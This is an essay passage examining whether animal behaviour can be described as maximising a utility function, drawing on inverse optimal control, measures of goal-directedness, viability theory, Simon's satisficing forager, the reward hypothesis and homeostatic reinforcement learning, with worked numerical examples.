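$$\frac{q}{r} = k(k - 2a).$$

If we know *a* and have watched the system long enough to know *k*, we can work out how much deviation matters relative to effort.

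Let *a* = 1, so that a deviation grows if left alone, much as a standing animal tips faster the further it leans. The table compares three stable rules, each starting from a deviation of 1.

| *k* | Implied *q*/*r* | Total squared deviation | Total squared effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.75 | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

The rule with *k* = 3 makes sense for a system in which deviation matters three times as much as effort. The rule with *k* = 1.5 is also stable, but it leads to more deviation and more total effort than *k* = 2, because correcting too gently lets the deviation linger. No cost function that penalises both deviation and effort can therefore favour *k* = 1.5.

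The formula still gives a cost function for *k* = 1.5, but *q*/*r* = −0.75, so deviation from zero lowers the cost. The rule minimises this cost only among controls that bring *x* to zero. Without that restriction, the best policy would be to do nothing, because the cost would fall without limit as *x* grew. The goal of reaching zero is therefore expressed by the restriction and no longer by the cost function.

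Kalman's negative answer also depends on which costs we allow. *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality* (2020) proves that for linear systems that change in discrete steps, any stabilising linear feedback is optimal for some positive quadratic cost, as long as the cost can depend on state and control jointly. Similarly, the rule with *k* = 1.5 in our example is optimal for the cost (*u* + *x*)² + 0.25*x*². Since *u* + *x* is *dx*/*dt*, this cost penalises rapid change instead of effort, so the rule is optimal for an animal that minds sudden movement, even though it made no sense for one that minds effort.

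So we can use inverse optimal control to reject a utility function only if we have decided beforehand what the function may depend on. Otherwise we can keep adding terms until the function makes the behaviour optimal. Biology sometimes gives us independent reasons for choosing what to include. For example, John McNamara and Alasdair Houston's canonical cost measures an action by its effect on future reproduction.

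### Everything maximises something

Taken to its limit, this gives the triviality argument. Any system, whether a mouse, a marble or a stone, maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, turn this into a theorem. They consider any system that takes inputs and gives outputs in discrete steps, and ask whether an observer could attribute to it a goal and beliefs that make its behaviour optimal. If the system is deterministic, at least one such attribution makes its behaviour the only optimal one. The proof attributes to the system the belief that a single departure from its actual behaviour would make success impossible. A system that behaves randomly also has attributions that make its behaviour optimal, but never the only optimal one.

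McGregor and colleagues show in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) that this last result changes when the system's memory is limited. Suppose a driver has to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether they have passed the first. A fixed rule always fails, because the driver either leaves at the first exit or never leaves. Tossing a coin at each exit works a quarter of the time, which is the best anyone can do without memory. So an animal that behaves erratically may still have a goal.

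The triviality argument is a problem for the selection reading. *Altruism and morality* (2025) objects that economists need to show more than that evolved behaviour is consistent with some utility function, because some function always fits. If a diner picks steak one day and fish the next, we can always suppose that something changed in between, such as a report about mad cow disease. The essay concludes that no evidence could refute utility maximisation. That is too strong for laboratory animals, because an experimenter can test a particular function on them, as Stauffer and colleagues did with their monkeys. But the objection does hold against anyone who says that evolution produces maximisers without saying what they maximise.

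The same problem arises in machine learning. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers use an agent's behaviour to infer what reward it is maximising. *Inverse stochastic optimal controls* (2020) places an early version of this method, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in the line of work that Kalman began. Researchers in this field usually assume they know how the environment responds to the agent's actions, which rules out the strange beliefs in McGregor and colleagues' proof, but many different rewards still fit the agent's behaviour.

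Suppose a vole runs along a hedge every evening to a patch of seeds at the far end. It may be after the seeds, or it may be after the cover and the seeds just happen to be where the hedge stops. A constant reward also fits, as it fits any behaviour. Watching the vole do the same thing on more evenings won't help us choose between these explanations, but moving the seeds might.

### Short descriptions and new situations

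The best reply to the triviality argument is the predictive reading, which requires a simple utility function that predicts new behaviour. The function "1 for whatever it does" predicts nothing, because nobody can write it out in full without already knowing the behaviour.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. They define a device as a set of reactions to inputs, and an agent as something that pursues a goal with occasional mistakes. They moved a triangle around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Starting with even odds on the two descriptions, they calculated how probable each path was under each one. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description came out hundreds of millions of times more probable. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent description came out more than 900 times more probable. The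 agent description was also more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away.

The results depend on which goals the observer allows. For a path that headed for one balloon and then switched to another, the agent description did much better than the alternative if goals could change along the way, and much worse if they couldn't. Running in circles might also have looked purposeful if Orseau and colleagues had allowed it as a goal, but they allowed only the four balloons.

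*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores a system by how much better a utility function predicts its behaviour than random guessing does. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2 and the highest score possible for one choice between two options. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that chooses at random scores zero. A mouse that always goes away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure does not distinguish maximising a utility function from minimising it.

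MacDermott and colleagues let the utility function depend on outcomes, such as where the mouse ends up, but not on the mouse's own actions. Otherwise, every deterministic system could get the top score. In a small simulated grid, they found that an optimal policy's score roughly halved when the target grew from one square to four, because more policies could reach the larger target by luck. For the same reason, an animal that only has to stay within a wide range of temperatures will be hard to tell from one that isn't trying to.

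Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure is objective. They replace the mouse with a stone that craves cheese. The stone can't move, so its optimal behaviour is the same as random behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives the stone zero, because a system can't score on an outcome it can't influence. But Rajcic and Søgaard also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, and argue that whether the mouse has any influence depends on how the observer sets up the model. They also ask whether the goal is this piece of cheese, any cheese, or not being hungry. They conclude that a score measures only how well a model fits a system. That seems right, but some models fit much better than others, and the difference shows up when the situation changes.

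If we treat the heater switch as a thermostat's decision and the room's temperature a moment later as the outcome, a thermostat set to 20 °C scores 0.69 at each decision, because it heats a room at 18 °C and doesn't heat one at 22 °C. But the rule "switch on when it is cold" predicts this behaviour as well as the goal does and is about as short, so Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat right on the boundary between agent and device. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) denies that the thermostat is a true agent, since it reacts without being able to evaluate alternatives.

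Levine describes what happens if someone connects the thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat switches the air conditioner on and makes the room colder still. We can predict this from the rule about the switch but not from the goal of 20 °C. For more ordinary changes, such as an open window, the goal is the more useful description, because we can use it to predict the temperature the room will end up at without working out how fast heat is escaping.

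The marble does worse. When released from rest on the side of a bowl, it always starts by rolling downhill, so it also gets 0.69 if we treat the direction of its first movement as a decision and its height a moment later as the outcome. But it then rolls past the bottom and up the other side, which a marble that "wanted" to be low would not do. In a bowl with two hollows, it can also come to rest in the shallower one. We could add that the marble wants to be low but can't climb, though this explanation is longer than the ordinary physics and predicts nothing more.

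A utility function is more useful for describing a mammal's behaviour. A cold mammal may shiver, curl up, burn more fuel or go somewhere warmer, and a single preference for warmth covers all of these as well as responses we haven't seen yet. We can also apply a version of Levine's test to mammals. Suppose a mouse has learned to enter a burrow to get warm, and we chill the burrow. If the mouse keeps entering whenever it is cold, it is behaving like the rewired thermostat. If it stops and looks for warmth somewhere else, the utility function has correctly predicted behaviour that the rule "enter the burrow when cold" does not.

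## Survival limits: constraints to satisfy or quantities to maximise?

Survival limits, such as the temperatures at which a mammal dies, only separate the states an animal can survive from those it can't. They don't rank the survivable states, as a preference for warmer burrows would. If a living thing's goal is just to stay within such limits, it may have no best state, and a utility function may be the wrong way to describe that goal.

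### Essential variables

Ashby built his theory of adaptive behaviour, in *Design for a Brain* (1952), around essential variables. If *x*(*t*) is the organism's state at time *t* and Ω is the set of states in which every essential variable is within its limits, then survival requires, in the notation of Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*,

$$x(t) \in \Omega \quad \text{for all } t \geq 0.$$

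Any path that stays inside Ω satisfies this condition, however much it wanders.

Ashby wanted to explain how an animal finds behaviour that keeps it inside Ω when it hasn't inherited that behaviour. His answer was ultrastability, which uses two feedback loops. In the first, the animal responds to its surroundings with its current behaviour. The second acts only when an essential variable leaves its limits, and it changes that behaviour, at random if necessary, until the variable comes back. Ashby built a machine that worked this way, called the homeostat. It had four connected units, each with a moving needle, and when a needle swung too far, a switch rewired that unit at random. The rewiring stopped as soon as all four needles settled, so the homeostat kept the first wiring that worked instead of searching for a better one.

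Wang and colleagues describe the second loop as changing the limits, Ω, whereas in Ashby's account it changes the behaviour and leaves them unchanged. Ashby's version makes more sense for organisms, because a cold animal can't survive by changing the temperature at which it dies.

### Alive but doomed

An animal can be inside all its limits now and still have no way of staying there. The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed a theory of this problem, and its central idea is the viability kernel, the set of states from which at least one course of action keeps the system within its limits for good. If the state changes at a rate *f*(*x*, *u*) that depends on the action *u*, the kernel is

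$$\text{Viab}(\Omega)=\{x_0\in\Omega : \text{some choice of actions } u(t) \text{ keeps } x(t)\in\Omega \text{ for all } t\ge 0\}.$$

Suppose a shrew burns one unit of energy an hour, dies when it has none left, and can replace what it burns once it reaches food. If it has 3 units and the food is 5 hours away, it is alive but outside the kernel. With 6 units it is inside the kernel, but it must set off at once to survive. If it rests for an hour first, it will have 5 units left and will run out just as it arrives. With 10 units, it can rest for four hours and still get there.

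The kernel resembles the closed set *R* in Virgo and colleagues' theorem, but they take the agent's behaviour as given, whereas the kernel depends on whether any behaviour would keep the agent alive. The kernel puts the shrews with 6 and 10 units in the same class, although most of us would rather be the one with 10. It also puts the shrew with 3 units in the same class as one that has 1 unit and is 9 hours from food. We could write the kernel as a utility function that is 1 inside and 0 outside. Under that function, the shrew with 6 units should leave now, which is correct, but the shrew with 10 units has no reason to prefer eating to resting.

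We could rank states inside the kernel by their distance from its edge. But measuring that distance requires deciding how many units of energy count the same as one hour, and the limits don't determine this. Lyapunov functions had the same problem, since many different rankings were consistent with the same motion.

### Simon's forager

If an animal only has to stay within survival limits, it might not need to rank its options. The economist Herbert Simon tried to show this in a 1956 paper, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, by describing a simple organism that survives without such a ranking.

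The organism moves along branching paths, and a few of the branch points have food. It can see a short way ahead. When it isn't hungry it rests or wanders, and when it is hungry it explores at random until it sees food, then goes straight there. Four quantities determine whether it lives:

- *p*, the proportion of branch points that have food;
- *d*, the number of paths leading on from each point;
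- *v*, the number of moves ahead that it can see;
- *H*, the number of moves it can make between meals before it starves.

Each move brings *d*<sup>*v*</sup> new points into view. The organism has to see food while it still has *v* moves left, or it won't reach it, so it has *H* − *v* moves in which to look. The chance that it sees none and starves is therefore

$$Q=(1-p)^{(H-v)\,d^{v}}.$$

Suppose only one point in 10,000 has food, ten paths lead on from each point, and the organism sees three moves ahead and can go 103 moves without eating. It can inspect 100,000 new points while there is still time to reach food, so its chance of starving on any one search is about 1 in 22,000. On average it sees food after 10 or 11 moves. If it could see only two moves ahead, it would starve on 36 per cent of its searches. *4.3 Simon’s satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose simulation of the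 model, also illustrates how much vision matters when resources are rare.

Simon extended the model to an organism with several needs, which must store enough for each to last while it attends to the others. With the numbers above, it takes about 14 moves to find and reach food. If water is equally scarce, stores that last 103 moves leave plenty of time to find both. The organism can look for whichever it is short of, without working out how much water a meal is worth. Simon concluded that we need not suppose it has a utility function. He called this way of choosing "satisficing", which means taking the first option that is good enough.

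*Models of my life 3*, an extract from Simon's autobiography, includes a short story he based on the model. A man called Hugo lives alone in a castle with innumerable rooms, a few of which contain a table laid with food. He can look through glass doors into the next five or six rooms. At first he eats whatever he finds and spends about three hours a day searching. Then he develops a taste for French bread, walks past a perfectly good meal because it comes with rye, and has to search for longer. This does him little harm at first because he has time to spare, but Simon hints at trouble to come. A ranking of meals is useful to Hugo only if the better meals are worth the extra walking.

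Simon's conclusion holds for the organism's internal processes, which the neural reading concerns, but it doesn't rule out the fitting reading. Before Hugo develops his tastes, a function that gives 1 to any adequate meal and 0 to no meal describes his choices between meals well enough. The model also doesn't show that natural selection would preserve a satisficer. A 1 in 22,000 chance of starving on each search adds up to more than 4 per cent over 1,000 searches. A rival that saw slightly further, or used its spare time to raise more young, would leave more descendants.

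### The reward hypothesis

Hamidi and Deacon make a stronger claim than Simon, that some goals of organisms can't be represented as maximising a single quantity. They argue against the reward hypothesis, which comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from numerical rewards. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in this hypothesis that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a reward the agent receives.

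Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a preference between lotteries over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. Their first four axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which give a utility function *u* on histories. We can always turn that function into rewards by setting the reward at each step equal to the change in utility, but that reward may then depend on all earlier observations and actions.

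The fifth axiom removes this dependence. It says that putting the same event *t* in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ(*t*), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on that event. Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference satisfies all five axioms exactly when its utility function can take the form

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where *t*·*h* is the event *t* followed by the history *h*, and *r*(*t*) is the reward for *t*.

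A thirsty rat seems to break the fifth axiom unless its thirst is part of what it observes. The rat prefers finding water to finding food, but if we put a long drink before both histories, it prefers the food, and no factor between 0 and 1 can reverse a preference. If the rat observes its thirst, finding water when thirsty and finding water after a long drink are different events. We used the same argument for the overheated lizard that chose the cold ledge. So the fifth axiom is not much of an obstacle for an organism that can sense its own condition, and the serious dispute is about completeness and independence.

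### Grass and grasshoppers

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon distinguish an organism's terminal goal, which is to persist long enough to replicate, from instrumental goals such as regulating its temperature. Heylighen and Joslyn draw a similar distinction in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness*, where survival is the primary goal and goals such as keeping warm or finding food serve it.

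Hamidi and Deacon's argument about the terminal goal starts from the result that a reward function requires complete preferences. They argue that evolution does not push all organisms towards one best design. It fills different niches with organisms that differ in their senses, behaviour and the limits within which they can live. Grass does not exclude grasshoppers, and neither is better than the other. Evolution requires only that each be viable, which is a minimum standard and not a quantity to maximise. They conclude that the terminal goal has no complete ordering, so no reward function can represent it.

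Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) also worry about completeness. They point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can only encode goals whose values are comparable. But Hamidi and Deacon's example doesn't count against completeness, because the axiom only requires one agent to be able to compare any two of its own options. A grasshopper chooses between two leaves, or between feeding and hiding, but never between being a grasshopper and being grass. The grasshopper and an antelope grazing next to it could each have complete preferences without any scale for ranking the two animals.

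The missing ranking would matter if evolution were an agent choosing between grass and grasshoppers. In Hamidi and Deacon's view, evolution has no purposes and can't have agency, so the missing ranking doesn't make anyone's preferences incomplete.

The minimum standard also satisfies completeness. An organism that cares only about being viable prefers every viable outcome to every non-viable one and is indifferent within each class, which is a complete ordering with many ties. Bowling and colleagues likewise distinguish being equally satisfied with an apple and a banana from having no preference about them at all.

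To find real incompleteness, we would have to look at one animal's choices. Suppose a bird shows no preference between a patch of seeds and a pool of water. If it is indifferent, a few extra seeds should make it choose the seeds. If it can't compare the two, adding a few seeds or a little water might make no difference. But the bird might also fail to respond because it didn't notice the extra seeds.

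### A budget for risk

Their argument about instrumental goals is better. Hamidi and Deacon accept that having many needs is no problem in itself, because a single drive function can combine the distances from several set points into one number. What they think resists a single number is the lethal limit. They argue as follows:

1. Physiological variables have limits beyond which the organism dies.
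2. A need with a lethal limit therefore works as a minimum standard to meet, not as a quantity to maximise.
3. An organism with such needs pursues goals like "gather food while keeping risk within a survival budget".
4. Goals of this form can violate independence.
5. Maximising an expected reward always satisfies independence, so no reward can represent these goals.

Bowling and colleagues had already shown that step 4 is correct for constrained Markov decision processes, in which an agent maximises one expected total while keeping other expected totals within limits. For example, suppose an animal wants as much food as possible but will not accept more than a 5 per cent chance of death. Option X offers 10 units of food and an 8 per cent chance of death, and option Y offers 2 units and a 2 per cent chance. The animal can also stay at home, which is safe but provides no food. The last column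 gives the scores for a different animal, which has no limit on its risk of death and counts a death as a loss of 100 units of food.

| Option | Expected food | Chance of death | With a 5% budget | With death priced at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 8% | Barred | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 2% | Allowed | 0 |
| Half X, half home | 5 | 4% | Allowed | 1 |
| Half Y, half home | 1 | 1% | Allowed | 0 |

The animal with the budget prefers Y to X, because X is barred. If a coin toss decides between each option and staying at home, both mixtures are allowed, and the animal prefers the one with X because it has more food. Mixing X and Y with the same third option in the same proportion has reversed the preference. This violates independence, so no utility function fits these choices.

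Continuity fails as well. Suppose option Z offers 6 units of food and exactly a 5 per cent chance of death. The animal prefers Z to Y and Y to X. But mixing even a small chance of X into Z raises the risk of death above 5 per cent, which makes the mixture worse than Y. So no mixture of Z and X is exactly as good as Y, although continuity requires one.

An animal like this may also do best by behaving randomly. If it chooses X with probability 5/8 and otherwise stays at home, its risk is exactly 5 per cent and it gets 6.25 units of food on average, which is more than any allowed option in the table. An animal that maximises expected reward and can observe its own state never needs to randomise, because some fixed choice is always at least as good.

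The animal that counts death as a fixed loss of food prefers X to Y both before and after mixing. The score of a mixture is the average of the scores of its parts, so mixing each option with staying at home halves the gap between them and can't reverse it. If death counts as a larger loss, 150 units of food, X scores −2 and Y scores −1, so the animal prefers Y. Mixing changes the scores to −1 and −0.5, and the animal still prefers Y.

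In *Interoceptive machine framework*, Candia-Rivera (2026) proposes a penalty of this kind for artificial agents modelled on organisms. Each internal variable has a preferred range, and the agent subtracts a weighted penalty from its reward when a variable leaves that range. Candia-Rivera suggests that this may stop task success from making up for severe internal disruption. But if the weight and the penalty are finite, a large enough reward would still make up for it. To prevent that, the designer must either cap the reward or let the penalty grow without limit.

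### From lethal limits to risk budgets

Both animals in the example die at the same body temperature, but only one violates independence, so the lethal limit can't be the cause of the violation. The cause is the 5 per cent budget, which is a limit on a probability. Hamidi and Deacon move from a lethal limit to a limit on a probability between steps 2 and 3 of their argument, and I think most of the difficulty for their conclusion comes from that move.

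Each possible history either stays within a limit on states or breaks it. If a vole's temperature must stay above 30 °C, every possible winter ends with the vole alive or dead, and a utility function can assign as low a number as we like to the outcomes in which it dies. A risk budget instead applies to the average over all possible histories.

This makes the budget an odd thing for an animal to have. Suppose the animal accepts the mixture of X and staying at home, and the coin lands on X. Its chance of death is now 8 per cent, which is over its budget, so if it applies the budget again it will refuse to go. To carry out the plan, it has to keep averaging that risk with the risk of the safe evening it would have had if the coin had landed the other way.

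Hamidi and Deacon also cite evidence from neuroscience, including findings that individual dopamine neurons respond to different features of a reward and that several bodily signals of reward act upstream of dopamine. This counts against the idea that the brain carries a single utility signal. But an animal can track food, water and danger separately and still combine them consistently when it chooses, so the evidence doesn't show that its choices violate independence.

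### Alive in spring

Survival can itself be the quantity that an animal maximises. Choose a date, such as 1 April, and let *u*(*h*) be 1 for every history *h* in which the animal is alive on that date and 0 for every other history. Its expected utility is then

$$\sum_h P(h)\,u(h)=P(\text{alive on 1 April}).$$

The utility function has only two values, like the one for the viability kernel, but its expected value can be anything from 0 to 1. When chance is involved, it can therefore rank options that a simple survival limit would treat as equal. If there is any risk that the shrew will meet an owl on the way, 10 units of energy are better than 6, provided the extra energy lets it wait for the owl to leave. The viability kernel is less useful here, because if every state carries some unavoidable risk of death, no course of action guarantees permanent survival and the kernel is empty.

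An animal that maximises this chance can look as if it has a risk budget. Suppose a fat vole has a 90 per cent chance of lasting the rest of the winter if it stays at home today, and a 95 per cent chance if it survives a trip for option X. The trip itself has an 8 per cent chance of killing it, so going out gives it 0.92 × 0.95, or about 87 per cent, and it should stay at home. For a lean vole, the chances might be 30 and 80 per cent. Going out then gives it about 74 per cent, so it should go. Both voles are maximising the same utility function, though an observer might conclude that hunger had raised the lean vole's risk budget. Biologists calculate such chances by working backwards from the chosen date, a method called dynamic programming.

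The action that maximises an animal's chance of survival can depend on the date chosen. Suppose hiding gives an animal a 99 per cent chance of living until tomorrow and a 50 per cent chance of living until spring, while foraging gives it 97 and 80 per cent. Hiding is better for surviving until tomorrow, but foraging is better for surviving until spring. Removing the date doesn't help, because a mortal animal has no chance of living for ever, whatever it does. The limits on the essential variables don't determine which date to use, and a salmon that dies after spawning is evidence that selection doesn't always favour survival to a late date.

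An absolute priority for survival would also not fit an ordinary utility function, because it would violate continuity. An animal with this priority would never accept any extra risk of death, however small, for any amount of food, and would use food only to choose between equally safe options. If it counted only today's dangers, it would stay in its burrow and starve. If it also counted starvation, it would almost always act like the animal that maximises its chance of reaching spring, because options are rarely exactly equal in safety.

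Real animals might still use something like a risk budget as a rule of thumb. A mouse could stay in its burrow whenever the smell of weasels was stronger than a certain level, and ignore fainter smells. Such a rule is easy to follow, like that of Simon's forager, and near the cutoff it could produce choices that no utility function fits. But the cutoff would be part of how the mouse decides, and would not be required by the mouse's lethal limits. The behaviour that would show a risk budget at work is refusing a risky option, then preferring it once both alternatives have been diluted with a safe one. Hamidi and Deacon do not cite an animal that does this.

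## Utility built from set points and from expected states

Unlike survival limits, a set point lets us rank the states an animal can survive, because we can treat states closer to it as better. One theory of motivation turns this ranking into a reward that the animal maximises. Another treats the states an organism is most likely to occupy as the ones it prefers.

### Hull's drives

In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that a departure from a set point produces a drive, and that an outcome is rewarding because it reduces that drive. Water rewards a thirsty rat because it makes the rat less thirsty. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, explain that a theory of reward needs something like this because natural environments don't award points as a video game does. A vole that eats a seed in a forest gets only sensations, such as its taste, and has to work out the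 seed's value itself.

Hull's theory dominated research on motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, but it had three problems. Animals eat and drink before they have any deficit. They also work for things that don't reduce any drive, such as a light that signals food. Food injected into a vein isn't rewarding, although it reduces the deficit as much as food the animal eats.

### Reward as a fall in drive

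Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, dealt with these problems by combining Hull's idea with reinforcement learning. They describe the animal's internal state as a list *H* of regulated quantities *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, each with a set point *h\**. The drive is

$$D(H)=\left(\sum_{i}|h_i^*-h_i|^{\,n}\right)^{1/m}.$$

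If *n* and *m* are both 2, this is the ordinary straight-line distance from the set points. (The 2014 paper says this happens when both are 1, but that setting simply adds up the separate deviations.) An outcome changes the internal state from *H* to *H* + *K*, and its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

$$r = D(H)-D(H+K).$$

Keramati and Gutkin choose *n* > *m* > 1 because the reward then has four properties that match animal behavior. Below the set point, a larger meal is more rewarding than a smaller one, and any meal is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. In one common test, each reward requires more lever presses than the last, and rats keep pressing for longer if they are hungrier or the rewards are bigger. The other two properties are that a strong need reduces the value of satisfying a different one, and that animals avoid risk.

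Suppose an animal is 2 units short of food, with *n* = 4 and *m* = 2. Its drive is √(2⁴) = 4, and eating one unit lowers the drive to 1, for a reward of 3. If the animal is also 3 units short of water, its drive is √(16 + 81), or about 9.8, and the same food gives a reward of about 0.8, while one unit of water would give about 4.2. This drop in the reward for food fits evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

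### Why seeking reward keeps the body stable

The theory's main result is that an animal maximising this reward also keeps itself close to its set points. Suppose each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1. If *D*ₜ is the drive at step *t*, the total discounted reward is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}(D_t-D_{t+1}) = D_0-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}D_t.$$

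This follows from how each drive affects the total reward. *D*₁ reduces the first reward by *D*₁ and raises the discounted second reward by γ*D*₁, for a net effect of −(1 − γ)*D*₁. Each later drive has the same effect, with one more factor of γ each time. The animal can't change *D*₀, so it can get more reward only by reducing the discounted sum of its future drives.

Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the set point. The version above covers an animal that never settles there, as long as its drive stays bounded and the path has no end. If the path stops away from the set point after *T* steps, an extra term, −γ<sup>*T*</sup>*D*<sub>*T*</sub>, remains, and the two aims may favour different paths.

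Without discounting (γ = 1), the rewards sum to the first drive minus the last. Suppose an animal's drive starts at 16. On one route it falls to 0 at the first step and stays there. On another it rises to 25 and then falls to 0. The total reward is 16 on both routes, although the second might kill the animal. With γ = 0.9, the total is still 16 on the first route but −9 + 0.9 × 25 = 13.5 on the second.

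Keramati and Gutkin's conclusion that animals need to discount future rewards to stay stable depends on defining reward as a change in drive. If the animal instead received a penalty at every step equal to its current drive, it would avoid the second route without discounting. The proof therefore shows that this definition of reward requires discounting, but it doesn't explain why animals discount.

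Set points yield a utility function once we know the shape of *D* and the discount factor. The utility of each possible history is the negative of the discounted sum of its drives, and the animal chooses the action with the highest expected utility. This also fits the form that Bowling and colleagues derived from their five axioms.

### A safe meal and a gamble

Suppose an animal has reserves of 2 and a set point of 6, and its drive is the square of its deficit, which is what *n* = 4 and *m* = 2 give for a single variable. Its deficit is 4, so its drive is 16. A sure meal of 2 units would lower the drive to 4, for a reward of 12. A gamble with an even chance of 0 or 4 units would earn a reward of either 0 or 16, which averages 8. The animal takes the sure meal, although both options offer 2 units on average.

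The choice depends entirely on the shape of the drive, as the table shows.

| Drive | Reward from a sure 2 units | Average reward from 0 or 4 units | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square of the deficit | 12 | 8 | Sure meal |
| The deficit itself | 2 | 2 | Indifferent |
| Square root of the deficit | 0.59 | 1 | Gamble |

All three animals have the same set point and rank these reserves in the same order. A set point alone therefore doesn't determine how an animal should treat risk. We had the same difficulty with Lyapunov functions.

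Keramati and Gutkin justify the first row partly by arguing that rare, large deviations might be life-threatening. That isn't always a reason to avoid risk, since an animal that needed 6 units to survive the night would have to take the gamble. They also argue that the difference between set points and settling points doesn't matter here. Their reason is that we can describe any system that settles by an energy function with its minimum at the settling point, and use that function as the drive. But all three drives in the table have their minimum in the same place, so we can't choose between them just by knowing where a system settles.

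The squared drive also predicts that a meal can be too big. A meal of six units would take the animal's reserves from 2 to 8, overshooting the set point of 6 by 2. Its reward would be 12, the same as for a meal of two units, which would leave the reserves 2 short. Eight units would give no reward, and anything larger would be a punishment. Older models, which multiply the size of a meal by the animal's hunger, predict that reward keeps rising with size, so an experiment could distinguish them from the squared drive.

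### Alcohol, water and salt

The theory's best evidence concerns anticipation, which Hull couldn't explain. Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature. In a 1980 experiment by Mansfield and Cunningham, rats received a daily injection of alcohol after a distinctive cue. Their temperature fell clearly on the first day, but this effect gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance.

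When the cue appears, the rat has no deficit to correct, so a theory based on its current drive gives it no reason to respond. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, the animal can either warm itself or do nothing at the cue. Warming up moves its temperature away from the set point at first but reduces the total deviation over the next 24 hours, so it brings more reward. The simulation explains when rats use the warming response, but not how they came to have it. Keramati and Gutkin predict that animals can also learn deliberate responses, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a signal predicts cold, whereas some rival theories treat all such anticipation as reflex.

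The second case is about how an animal knows what an outcome is worth. In a 1969 experiment, McFarland trained thirsty animals to peck a green key for water. He then made the green key useless and introduced a yellow one. For one group, the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, and they soon switched to it, then slowed down as their thirst went away. For the other group, it delivered the same amount through a tube into the stomach, and they never switched. Yet water quenched thirst equally well by either route. When McFarland split the water between mouth and tube in different proportions, the animals stopped after the same total amount.

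To explain this, Keramati and Gutkin suppose that the animal calculates its reward from an estimate of *K* based on taste and smell, while its internal state changes by the true *K*. The animal doesn't taste water delivered through a tube, so the estimate is zero and so is the reward. This also accounts for Hull's problem with food injected into a vein. Saccharin contains no energy, but its sweetness makes animals overestimate how much it will reduce their hunger. However, Keramati and Gutkin also cite work by de Araujo and colleagues on food reward without taste-receptor signals, so taste can't be the only source of the estimate.

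Explaining an animal's desire for saccharin as the result of a wrong estimate would be too easy if the same explanation could be used whenever an animal wanted something useless. Salt is a better test, because we know more about how it tastes to a rat. Rats normally avoid strong salt solutions but drink them eagerly when short of sodium. In that state, they prefer sodium chloride to potassium chloride, but take lithium chloride as readily as sodium chloride. Lithium activates the same taste fibres as sodium, and potassium doesn't.

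Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, reproduced these choices with simulated rats. This is weaker support than it sounds, because they tuned the model to real rats' choices between sodium and potassium and gave sodium and lithium the same starting estimate, so the equal preference for lithium was largely built in. The comparison with dopamine is more informative. Without further tuning, the model's learning signal was large when a sodium-deprived animal tasted sodium and shrank as the animal recovered, much as the dopamine response does in rats. This is the same kind of evidence for the neural reading of utility as the recordings from monkeys.

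### One reward, several bodies

In the 2014 model, the internal state changes only when the animal acts. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) points out that such an animal only has to reach its set point once and can then do nothing for ever. In the paper's own model, the internal state drifts continuously, so the animal has to keep eating and resting. The sequel, *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024), simulates an animal that gets tired and has to find two hidden resources in a square enclosure. The animal learned to regulate both.

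A body that changes by itself also makes it harder to infer the drive from behaviour. Biologists who study nutrition sometimes give an animal only one food, with the wrong balance of nutrients, and see when it stops eating. Suppose an animal needs 10 units of protein and 10 of carbohydrate, but its only food has three times as much carbohydrate as protein. Different species follow different rules:

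- An animal that gets as close as possible to its target eats 4 units of protein and 12 of carbohydrate.
- One that balances the shortfall against the excess eats 5 and 15.
- One that regulates protein and ignores carbohydrate eats 10 and 30.

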